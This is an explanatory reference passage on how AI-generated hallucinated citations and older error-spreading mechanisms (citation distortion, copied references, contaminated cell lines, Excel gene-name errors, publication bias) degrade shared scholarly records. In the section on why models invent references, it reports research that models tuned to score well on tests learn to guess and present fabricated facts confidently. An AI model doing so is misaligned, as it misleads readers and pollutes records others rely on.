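# Degradation of shared epistemic infrastructure as a slow-moving AI risk

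## What is shared epistemic infrastructure, and what would it mean for it to degrade?

Shared epistemic infrastructure is the shared records and institutions that people rely on to find and check knowledge. It includes citations between scientific papers, encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, and datasets that researchers and companies reuse. These records have always contained errors, but large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, are a new source of errors. Some researchers now consider a gradual loss of reliability in these records one of the risks of AI.

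*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in the journal *Nature*, describes a small case from early 2026 that illustrates the idea. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, automatically notified Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac is a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies how to spot fabricated papers. The title in the reference resembled that of a manuscript he had posted online in 2021. But the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, which had never published the work, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper) did not lead to the manuscript. Cabanac immediately suspected that an AI had made up the reference.

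The citation was a corrupted version of a real one, to *Tortured phrases* (2021), which Cabanac wrote with Labbé and Magazinov about a dubious writing style in scientific papers. The dental paper, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), tests whether ChatGPT can estimate a practice's carbon emissions. It warns in its introduction that such tools fabricate sources. Duane told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped to find candidate references and that he and his co-authors had checked them all. He called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and said it slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. Cabanac reported it in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March.

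A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by an LLM, to a work that does not exist. Cabanac's case is borderline because the title was close to a real one. If we know only that a reference doesn't appear in bibliographic databases, we can call it unmatched, which leaves open whether a machine invented it or garbled a real one.

### From a chatbot to the record

A bad reference passes several points where somebody might catch it. It starts in an LLM's output, where it looks like the correct references around it. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly a fifth of the 176 references cited works that don't exist, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI. An author who reuses such a list has to look up every reference to find the bad ones.

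Many authors then post their manuscript as a preprint, a version that anyone can read before a journal has judged it. Preprint sites screen submissions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators at arXiv, one of the largest of these sites, reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references but do not systematically audit reference lists.

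In peer review, other specialists read a manuscript submitted to a journal and advise the editor whether to publish it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, names novelty, significance and validity as the main things reviewers are asked to assess, and argues that validity often takes the most labour because the reviewer has to rebuild the argument from the prose. Looking up fifty references takes time away from that work. Publishers say they also check references, and some now use software to do it, yet the dental paper was published with its bad reference.

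Once the reference is published, search indexes can pick it up. Software builds these databases by reading papers across the web and extracting their details. Google Scholar's *Search Help* explains that some results are labelled "citation" and have no link because other papers refer to these works but the software has not found them online. Such entries are useful because much real scholarship is not online, but an invented paper can get one in the same way. According to the help page, Google Scholar normally adds new papers several times a week, but corrections to existing records take six to nine months, or a year or longer, because the software must first revisit the source website. The index might therefore not reflect the dental journal's March correction before the autumn.

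Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear only in other papers' reference lists. An author checking whether one of these works exists may find its entry there. Invented references can also recur because authors copy from earlier reference lists and LLMs are trained on many of the same open-access papers. Even Zhao and colleagues' own audit could have accepted an invented title that enough authors had copied, because it counted a reference as real if Google Scholar gave consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title.

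### Why a language model invents references

An LLM learns in two stages (Chen, 2025, *Beyond Tools*). It first practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, the training corpus. Developers then refine it to follow instructions. The trained model composes a reply one token at a time, and it doesn't consult a library catalogue unless the developer has connected it to a search tool.

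The result can be a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that the model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT's answer, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", sounds like the title of a computer science thesis.

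Their explanation turns on the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Spelling follows regularities that a model can pick up from many examples. A birthday follows none. To make this precise, they imagine a yes-or-no test in which the model must sort valid statements from errors, and they use the probability that the model assigns to each statement as its answer. They then prove a lower bound on how often the model will generate errors:

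error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − (miscalibration)

The two subtracted terms are often small, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and because the first stage of training tends to leave a model's probabilities well calibrated, meaning they match the frequencies in the text. For facts without a pattern, the share a model gets wrong after this stage should therefore be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training corpus. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

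References look like a bad case of the same thing. Their form is very regular, but the link between authors and title is close to arbitrary, and most papers are mentioned only a few times. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session therapy in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed first author has published on that subject, and the listed co-authors have published with the first author. The DOI starts like the journal's real ones, and the page range fits the volume.

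Even so, models don't have to make up answers, since a model that answers "I don't know" commits no error. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess. Readers often can't tell from the wording that an answer is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that about 75% of wrong answers in its experiments carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a word like "probably" is a useful warning, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

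### What the term covers

The term "epistemic infrastructure" goes back to *Epistemic infrastructure in the rise of the knowledge economy* (2006), a chapter by the information scholars Margaret Hedstrom and John Leslie King. In the definition that Chen quotes from it, the term covers the structures that allow people, alone and together, to "know what they know and to do what they do". Hedstrom and King came to the subject through institutions that collect and keep things. In a 2003 paper, cited in the ISKO knowledge organisation encyclopedia's entry *Libraries, archives and museums (LAM)*, they called the split between libraries for published works and archives for unpublished ones a fairly recent product of industrial specialisation.

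Later writers defined the idea differently. *Sustaining Knowledge Infrastructures* (2025) uses Paul Edwards's 2010 definition of networks of "people, artifacts, and institutions that routinely generate, share, and maintain specific knowledge", with weather forecasts and labour statistics as typical products. In *Why democracies need epistemic infrastructures*, the political theorist Lisa Herzog uses a broader definition that includes schools, even-handed news media and the regulation of social media, and calls these public goods that democracies owe their citizens. Ma's definition covers only science, specifically the artifacts, workflows and norms through which researchers produce, review and accept claims.

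Citation networks, encyclopedias and datasets are the most useful parts of this infrastructure to watch for the effects of AI, because outsiders can inspect them entry by entry. Citations let readers trace a claim to the work that supports it. Encyclopedias summarise many sources and direct readers to them. Datasets let researchers analyse observations without collecting them again, and give developers text and images for training AI models. Material also passes between them. Wikipedia's editors cite journals, and AI developers train models on Wikipedia. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) warns that AI-written articles accepted there would pass into the training data of later models.

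### Four ways a record can get worse

Shared epistemic infrastructure degrades most plainly when invented material enters it, such as a reference to a paper nobody wrote or a dataset row that records no observation. Invented references are comparatively easy to audit because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a cited work either exists or does not.

Distortion of real material is harder to catch. An author may cite a genuine paper for a claim it does not support (a miscitation), or an AI summary may drop the condition under which a finding held. Anyone who looks up the source will find that it exists, but only someone who reads and understands it will notice the error. Zhao and colleagues consider miscitations more prevalent than invented citations, and say reliable methods for detecting them are still being developed. Invention and distortion are both forms of pollution, the entry of false,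 invented or unverifiable material into a shared record. Ma uses "epistemic pollution" somewhat more broadly, for any work that looks like a scientific contribution but is unreliable, including careless papers that nobody would call fraudulent.

A record can also lose variety even if every entry in it is true. Zhao and colleagues traced hallucinated references to real researchers and found that these researchers had 68.8% more publications than those who received comparable genuine citations. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. None of these genuine references is an error, but together they narrow what readers come across. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal essay, argues much more broadly that generative AI builds the majority's way of knowing into the infrastructure of knowledge, where rules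 about a model's outputs cannot reach it. Its argument is based on how developers build models, and the citation data support only a small part of it.

Depletion, finally, is the loss of the human contributions and checking that keep a record accurate. Editors leave, reviewers turn down requests, and tables stop being updated. A record can become inaccurate this way even if nothing false is added, because an article that was right five years ago can go out of date. Pollution makes depletion more harmful. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) observes that open platforms need increasing moderation as AI-generated content arrives, whether or not the people posting it mean well. If moderators are leaving at the same time, errors stay up longer.

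### Why the damage would be slow, and how one would know

"Slow-moving" refers to how the harm builds up; AI use itself may spread very fast. Each error is small. The reference to Cabanac, for example, changed no finding about dental practices. No single event marks the damage either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an erosion in which no single use of AI undermines shared knowledge but the collective effect does. The citation data fit this description. Zhao and colleagues found invented references scattered thinly over many papers, and few papers had mostly invented references, so removing a handful of culprits would do little to fix the problem.

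The burden also comes later and falls on other people. ChatGPT may have saved the dental authors time, but Cabanac had to investigate and the journal's staff had to issue a correction. Ma notes that, in general, an author does the work of writing a paper once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to do the work of checking it again.

One test of whether the scholarly record is degrading is whether the share of bad references rises. A count of them is not enough, because it also grows with the literature, and scholars published roughly 7 million works in 2025, by Naddaf and Quill's figure. If the literature doubles and authors take the same care, the number of errors doubles too, but a reader who picks a reference at random is no worse off. Measuring a rise in the share requires a baseline, because some references have always failed to match. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from the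 years before LLMs were widely used, when the unmatched share was fairly stable, and counted only the excess over it as hallucination.

Another sign of degradation is that checking takes more work, which can happen even if the share of errors stays the same. A knowledgeable reader spots a misspelt name at a glance, but has to run one or more searches to check a reference whose authors, journal and page range all look right. Ma makes the argument about whole papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which kept out a good deal of unreliable work before any reviewer saw it. AI has reduced the effort of writing more than the effort of checking. The system holds up only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity. Better AI may help with checking too, but Ma doubts that it will help enough, partly because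 careless or dishonest authors can keep using worse tools. This doubt is more convincing for complicated scientific claims than for references, which software can look up by the thousand.

The last test is whether justified trust falls. Justified trust is how far a reader can reasonably rely on an entry without checking it, which can differ from how much people actually trust it. They may lose faith in a sound record after a scandal, or go on believing in one that has decayed. An entry in a search index is good evidence that a paper exists as long as nonexistent papers seldom get entries. If nonexistent papers get entries more often, every entry becomes weaker evidence, including the entries for genuine papers, and a careful reader has to do a check that used to be unnecessary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people would eventually give up trying to tell true from false, which it calls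 "epistemic learned helplessness". This would look much the same as a sensible increase in caution in a survey that only asked people how much they trust what they read.

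## How did errors spread through science before AI?

Long before LLMs, scientists passed on errors by citing papers they had not checked and working with materials they had not tested. Later counts of some of these errors show how a wrong or exaggerated claim can become accepted with little or no fraud, and they provide a baseline for judging what AI has changed.

### How citation turned a guess into a fact

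Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many specialists came to believe that beta amyloid, a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) examined how that belief formed. He searched the medical index PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim up to October 2007, and found 242. He recorded what each paper said about the claim and which papers it cited in support, and built a network of 675 citations. He also separated the papers that reported experiments on patients' muscle from those that only repeated or built on the claim.

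Four of the experimental papers supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported largely the same data. Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Later authors left out the contrary results, which nobody had rebutted. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the omission, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, and its members rarely cited their own contrary findings.

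Reviews then amplified the claim. A review article summarises other people's work and usually contains no new experiments, but papers often cite one as evidence. Greenberg measured the effect by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, forty paths run from those papers to the experiments, without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to about 220,000. The contrary view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Path counts always grow faster than citation counts, so the 777-fold rise is less dramatic than it sounds. It is more telling that four reviews, all by one research group, lay on 95% of the paths, and that no review mentioned the contrary data. Newcomers who began with the reviews, as is sensible, would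 not have learned that those data existed.

In the last of Greenberg's three distortions, authors turned a hypothesis into a fact without any new evidence. Some papers said that beta amyloid accumulates before the other abnormalities in the muscle, which would mean it might be a cause of the disease rather than a by-product. One experimental paper had suggested that its deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come first, and cited the experimental paper as support. Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this claim, with 37 supporting citations, nine of which were to papers that didn't mention timing. Other authors reversed a finding. One study had found no beta amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirmation.

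The same distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg used freedom-of-information law to request 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received nine. Eight of the nine contained at least one of the distortions.

He studied a single claim, so his results don't show how common such networks are. He also had to interpret what each paper meant, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers, though these included all the experimental ones. He examined why people believed the claim and did not test whether it was true. To test how much the neglect mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. He suggests that many authors didn't know of the contrary data and trusted their colleagues' summaries. That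 would be reasonable for each of them, but it would still leave the field with a belief that few people had checked.

### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a short letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction, or about one for every 3,000 patients treated. This may well have been right for hospital patients, though the letter omitted doses and methods. It had no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years. But its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", did not mention hospitals, so anyone who cited it from the title alone would miss that the finding covered only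 hospital patients.

The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* retells the journalist Sam Quinones's account, in which the letter drew little attention until a paper in the journal *Pain* cited it in 1986. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the letter's own journal published around the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing paper presented the letter. Of the 608 papers, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 papers, more than half, must therefore have done both.

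Some authors claimed much more than the letter did. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reproduces examples that Leung and colleagues collected. A 1998 paper stated that pain patients without a history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". A 2001 paper cited the letter as "solid data" while criticizing medicine for relying too much on anecdotes. A 2014 paper on morphine for cancer patients still called the letter a study.

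Leung and colleagues believe these citations eased doctors' fears of addiction and so contributed to the opioid crisis, in which prescription opioids killed more than 183,000 Americans between 1999 and 2015. Their data can't establish whether this happened or how much it mattered, because they cover how papers described the letter, but not what doctors read or why they prescribed opioids. The timing is also inconclusive, because citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. The letter could have helped to sell the drug, or the drug's marketing could have led more papers to cite the letter. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

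The evidence about the drug itself is better. Alpert and colleagues compared US states with different levels of exposure to OxyContin at its launch. They estimated that the more exposed states would have had 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths a year between 1996 and 2017 if they had started with the lower exposure, according to Penn LDI's *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*. Neither this study nor any other has measured how much the letter itself persuaded doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care, and treat its use as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. That seems the safest reading, since the letter provided a respectable reference for a message that had powerful commercial backing.

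### Estimating how many references are copied

In both cases, authors seem to have taken claims from other papers without looking closely at the evidence. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002) used misprints in references to estimate how common this is. If many papers give the same wrong page number for the same source, most of their authors probably copied the reference from another paper.

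Their main example is a famous physics paper that Kosterlitz and Thouless published in 1973. By late 2002 it had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of these contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Chance can't explain that many repeats, because even if one misprint in fifty took this form, we would expect to see it only about four times.

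The simplest version of the inference assumes that the first author to make each misprint had consulted the original and mistyped it, and that everyone who repeated it had copied:

share who consulted the original ≈ different misprints ÷ all misprints = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 23%

The first author to make a misprint may also have been copying. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) addresses this with an argument that holds either way. Authors repeated the 45 misprints 151 times, or about 3.4 times each. Authors who copy don't know whether a reference is correct, so they should copy correct references about as often as misprinted ones. Each reference taken from the original paper therefore has, on average, about 3.4 copies descended from it, so one reference in every 4.4, again 23%, comes from the original. Corrections for copying slips and for the limited number of citations lower the figure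 to 22% and then to 17%. The same method gave figures from 11% to 58% for twelve well-known papers, and a combined estimate of 18%. The paper concludes that authors copy roughly 70–90% of references from other papers' lists.

Some authors repeated their own misprint in several papers, and removing those repeats raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. When the two researchers checked 88 supposedly misprinted references against the articles, 16 were correct. Neither problem changes the overall conclusion much.

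The more serious weakness is the inference that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper. Someone can read a paper carefully and still paste its reference from a colleague's list because the formatting is already done. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove the inference, and defend it as the simplest explanation. Their 2002 paper also counts anyone who took the details from a trusted database as a "reader", whether or not they opened the cited paper. So they estimated where references come from, which is related to reading but isn't a measure of it.

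Repeated errors in content are better evidence of copying, since an author who had the source open would probably notice them. *Theory of citing* describes a small study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Two later writers, Cole and Cole, had misquoted the passage in three places. Of the seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, six repeated all three mistakes.

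Copying also makes citation counts a poor sign that many people have checked a paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled scientists who pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. In this model, papers that already have citations gain more, whatever their merits. Of some 18,500 papers from the journal *Physical Review D*, 44 had at least 500 citations, and the model produced about the same number after they tuned it to those data. We should therefore expect skewed citation counts even if nobody judges quality. This doesn't prove that famous papers owe their fame to luck, since a model that depended on quality might fit the data as well.

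The same data had misled the two researchers themselves, who first reported that the set contained over 24,000 papers. But 5,735 of the 24,295 entries were misprinted references listed as separate papers, and these had collected about 5% of all the citations. Human errors were thus creating entries for nonexistent papers, and adding citations to them, well before LLMs could generate any.

### How often references fail to support the claim

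Miscitations can mislead readers, while misprints mostly waste their time. Medical researchers have been counting miscitations since the 1980s. They sample references from published articles, read the sources, and judge whether each one supports the statement it is cited for. In a serious error, the source doesn't support the statement at all. One early study found claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome attributed to sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

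Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references were wrong in some way and 11.9% were seriously wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025) repeated the analysis with 46 studies and about 32,000 references in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

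This large apparent improvement comes from a change in how the rate was calculated. Articles cite each source about 1.6 times on average, but some of the older studies counted every error and divided by the number of sources instead of the number of citations, which made the rate too high. Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the update, and got 17.0% when they applied the correction to the 28 studies from 2015. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and got 14.5%. The new estimate may be too low, because studies that reported proper counts had a higher error rate (21.5%) than those for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations (12.7%).

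The total also includes cases in which an author cites a review for a finding that came from another paper. Many researchers count this as an error, though the claim itself may be true. The 8% figure, about one reference in twelve, is a better measure of miscitation in the strict sense. Results vary widely between studies, so the figure is a poor guide to any particular journal, and a journal's prestige is only a weak sign of accurate citation. Most of these errors concern points that matter to the article. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong references to be highly important for the article's message and 5% to be negligible.

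Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the rate of inaccurate medical citations across studies of articles from 1984 to 2022, despite decades of advice to authors to read what they cite. The rate is a useful baseline for citation errors before AI, and Baethge and Jergas remark that it may be one of the last such figures that AI has barely affected. It is not a baseline for invented references, because nearly all of the cited sources exist.

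### Mislabelled cells and altered gene names

Errors also spread through the materials and data that scientists share. Much biomedical research relies on cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for years and pass on to each other. The first human line to grow indefinitely was HeLa, which a Baltimore laboratory established in 1951 from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks. HeLa cells multiply so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. Because the label on the flask stays the same, a laboratory that believes it is studying liver or throat cells may be studying cervical cancer cells.

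Misidentified cells spread easily between early laboratories. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026), laboratories sent cells to one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. In 1967 Stanley Gartler published evidence that the HeLa cell line had replaced the original cells in 18 other lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later showed that it had contaminated more than 40. Many colleagues responded with disbelief and resentment.

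In *The ghosts of HeLa*, published fifty years after Gartler's warning, Horbach and Halffman (2017) found 32,755 articles that reported research on misidentified cells, and estimated that half a million other papers had cited them. They call this estimate conservative and found no sign that the problem was shrinking. These papers are not necessarily wrong, because some experiments would give the same result in any human cell, and a paper may cite an affected article for something unrelated to the cells. But readers can't tell which results to doubt if the article carries no warning.

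Later evidence suggests the warnings have had only a limited effect. *Cell line authentication* (2022) describes three years of screening at a journal that asked authors to prove the identity of their cells. About 65% of 747 manuscripts arrived without valid proof. Of the 4,138 human cell lines in them, 216 (5.2%) were misidentified, and HeLa was the contaminant in 44% of those cases. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* (2024) looked at eight HeLa-contaminated lines that researchers had used to study a cancer of the upper throat. Publications using those lines, and citations to them, kept rising after the contamination was officially announced.

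Spreadsheet software caused a similar problem in genetics. Scientists often publish lists of genes as spreadsheets, and Microsoft Excel automatically converts some gene names into dates, such as MARCH1 into the first of March. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann and colleagues (2016) wrote a program to search for these conversions in 35,175 Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then opened the suspect files to confirm each case. Of 3,597 articles with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained at least one altered name. Prestigious journals did worse, perhaps because their articles come with more and larger datasets.

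The finding received attention but changed little. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) scanned files from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of 11,117 articles, with no decline after the 2016 report. Part of the increase came from better detection, because their program also caught names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal code for dates, so comparing the two percentages can't establish that the problem was getting worse. *Gene Updater* (2022) reported date errors in 28 of 81 files in a small check of articles from June 2022.

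An altered gene name in a supplementary file may not affect the article's own conclusions, since the authors may have done their analysis before they opened the list in Excel. But it harms people who reuse the list, and they cannot always recover the original name. For example, MARC1 and MARCH1 are different genes, but Excel turns both into the same date. Unless the file also describes the gene, nobody can tell from it which one the authors meant.

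### Why the errors lasted

In all these cases, passing on an error took almost no effort. An author copied a line from a reference list, a laboratory accepted a flask from a colleague, or someone opened a file in Excel. Checking took far more work. Greenberg had to search 766 papers to reconstruct the history of one belief, and a laboratory that doubts the identity of its cells needs a genetic test. Ma's argument about the unequal effort of writing and checking papers therefore also applies to science before AI.

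But effort can't be the whole explanation, because the opioid letter was only five sentences long. Anyone who found a copy could have read it in a minute, but researchers lacked a reason to. They seldom faced consequences for a wrong citation, and each new paper that repeated the claim made checking it seem less necessary. Circular sourcing, in which a reference work comes to cite a publication that had copied from it, also relies on people trusting a claim because it is repeated.

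People eventually found all of these errors, but it usually took a decade or more. Gartler exposed the HeLa contamination 16 years after the line began. Greenberg published his analysis about 14 years after the last of the neglected experiments. The altered gene names had been appearing for at least 11 years when Ziemann and colleagues counted them. The opioid letter had been in print for 37 years before the journal attached a note warning readers that it had been "heavily and uncritically cited."

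Finding an error didn't reliably lead scientists to correct it. Laboratories kept using contaminated cells and publishing altered gene names after the warnings, just as authors keep citing retracted papers. The opioid letter is a partial exception, since by 2017 far fewer authors were citing it as proof that addiction was rare. That decline began before Leung and colleagues published their count, so their analysis can't have caused it. By then, overdose deaths had given doctors a strong reason to doubt the claim.

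These cases are also a biased sample, because we know only about the errors that somebody found. Several were unusually easy to find. A repeated misprint leaves a visible trace, and a program can search for dates in a column of gene names. An error that leaves no such trace, in a field where nobody has gone back to count errors, would not appear in any of these studies.

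## When does an error die out, and when does it accumulate?

A record can take in false entries every day without becoming less reliable, because new, accurate entries dilute the errors and people correct some of them. Whether errors accumulate depends on whether they are copied faster than they are diluted and corrected.

### A simple model of errors in a growing record

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are made up. A record grows at a rate g per year, and a share p of the new items carry fresh errors. Authors copy existing errors into new items at a rate c, so at 4% a year, 100 errors produce four copies. People correct errors at a rate d. If s is the share of all items that are wrong, then each year

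change in s = pg + (c − d − g)s

The first term is the supply of fresh errors. In the bracket, copying adds errors, correction removes them, and growth dilutes them. If copying is slower than growth and correction together, the share settles at the level where the change is zero:

s = pg ÷ (g + d − c)

Suppose that 1% of new items carry fresh errors, the record grows by 5% a year, and each year people correct 2% of existing errors and copy 4% of them. The share of items in the record with errors then settles at (0.05 × 0.01) ÷ (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.04), or about 1.7%. If people corrected errors as fast as they copied them, it would settle at 1%, the same as the share of new items with fresh errors.

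The result becomes very sensitive as copying approaches the limit, which is 7% in this example:

| Copying rate per year | Long-run share of errors | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 10 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 14 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 23 |
| 6% | 5.0% | 69 |
| 6.5% | 10% | 139 |
| 7% | none: rises by 0.05 percentage points a year | – |

Above 7% the rise speeds up, until so much of the record is wrong that the model no longer makes sense.

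The last column matters for judging a new source of error. Suppose a new technology doubles the share of fresh errors to 2% overnight. The long-run share of errors in the whole record also doubles, to 3.3%, but after one year the actual share has risen only from 1.67% to 1.72%. A small effect on the whole record in the first few years is therefore weak evidence that the eventual effect will be small. Recent items are better evidence because their error rate rises immediately, from 2.3% to 3.3%.

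Faster growth of the record could lower or raise the share of errors. If the record grew by 10% a year and copying stayed at 4%, dilution would bring the share down to 1.25%. But authors copy errors while writing new items, so more writing probably means more copying. If the growth and copying rates both doubled, the share would rise to 2.5%.

The model's biggest simplification is that it counts all errors equally. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that an invalid finding does little harm if everyone ignores it, but can misdirect years of research and treatment if a field accepts it, as happened with the claim that stress causes ulcers. The model also assumes that checkers can keep pace with errors. If they can handle only a fixed number a year, the correction rate falls as errors multiply, so more go uncorrected. With no correction, the share in the example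 would settle at 5%.

### How publication bias turns false claims into facts

False claims can also gain acceptance without anyone copying a mistake. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a scientific community that tests a claim repeatedly until it accepts the claim as fact or rejects it. All positive results, which support the claim, are published, but only some negative ones are, because authors don't write up the rest or journals don't want them. Readers see only the published results and don't allow for the missing ones.

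These readers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

after a positive result, multiply the odds by (1 − β) ÷ α

after a negative result, multiply the odds by β ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the chance that an experiment supports a false claim, and β is the chance that it fails to support a true one. Nissen and colleagues measure belief by the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true, so each result raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. If α is 5% and β is 20%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75.

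Suppose that 100 laboratories test a false claim. About five will get a positive result by chance and 95 a negative one. If they all publish, readers will reject the claim. If they publish every positive result but only one in twenty negative ones, readers see about five of each. A positive result carries more weight than a negative one, so a reader who started at even odds ends up with odds of more than 400 to 1 in favor of the false claim.

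If too few negative results are published, each new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident of it on average. With the error rates above, this happens when negative results are less than about 10% as likely as positive ones to be published. For experiments that miss a true effect 40% of the time, Nissen and colleagues found that false claims are likely to become accepted if that figure is below 20%. If experiments support false claims 25% of the time, the threshold is about 30%. Below the threshold, demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help, because the extra evidence has the same bias.

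Real publication rates for negative results can be this low. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive but only three of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were presented as positive. Drug companies had a commercial interest in these results, so the figures may not be typical. But the basic model assumes that researchers analyse their data honestly. If they try several analyses and report only one that gives a positive result, the true rate of false positives might be 25% while readers still assume 5%. Some false claims would then become accepted even if every negative result were published. Publishing a negative result also doesn't help much if hardly anyone cites it, as happened with the contrary findings on beta amyloid.

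In the model, true claims almost always gain acceptance. Negative results may also become easier to publish once a claim is well established, because they are then surprising, and this would greatly reduce the number of false claims that become accepted. Something like this seems to have happened in evolutionary biology, where the first papers on body symmetry and mating success all reported strong links and later ones increasingly found none. Nissen and colleagues limit their argument to modest claims that rest on one or two dozen studies. They exclude findings such as the link between smoking and cancer, for which the evidence is massive and which well-funded opponents had strong reasons to attack.

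### When evaluators favour their own view

Scientists also decide whose careers continue, which can protect a false theory even when the evidence against it is public. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but doesn't prevent it. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) tests this argument with a model of two rival paradigms, or frameworks for research, one of which describes the world better. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Followers of the better paradigm do better work on average, though luck plays a part.

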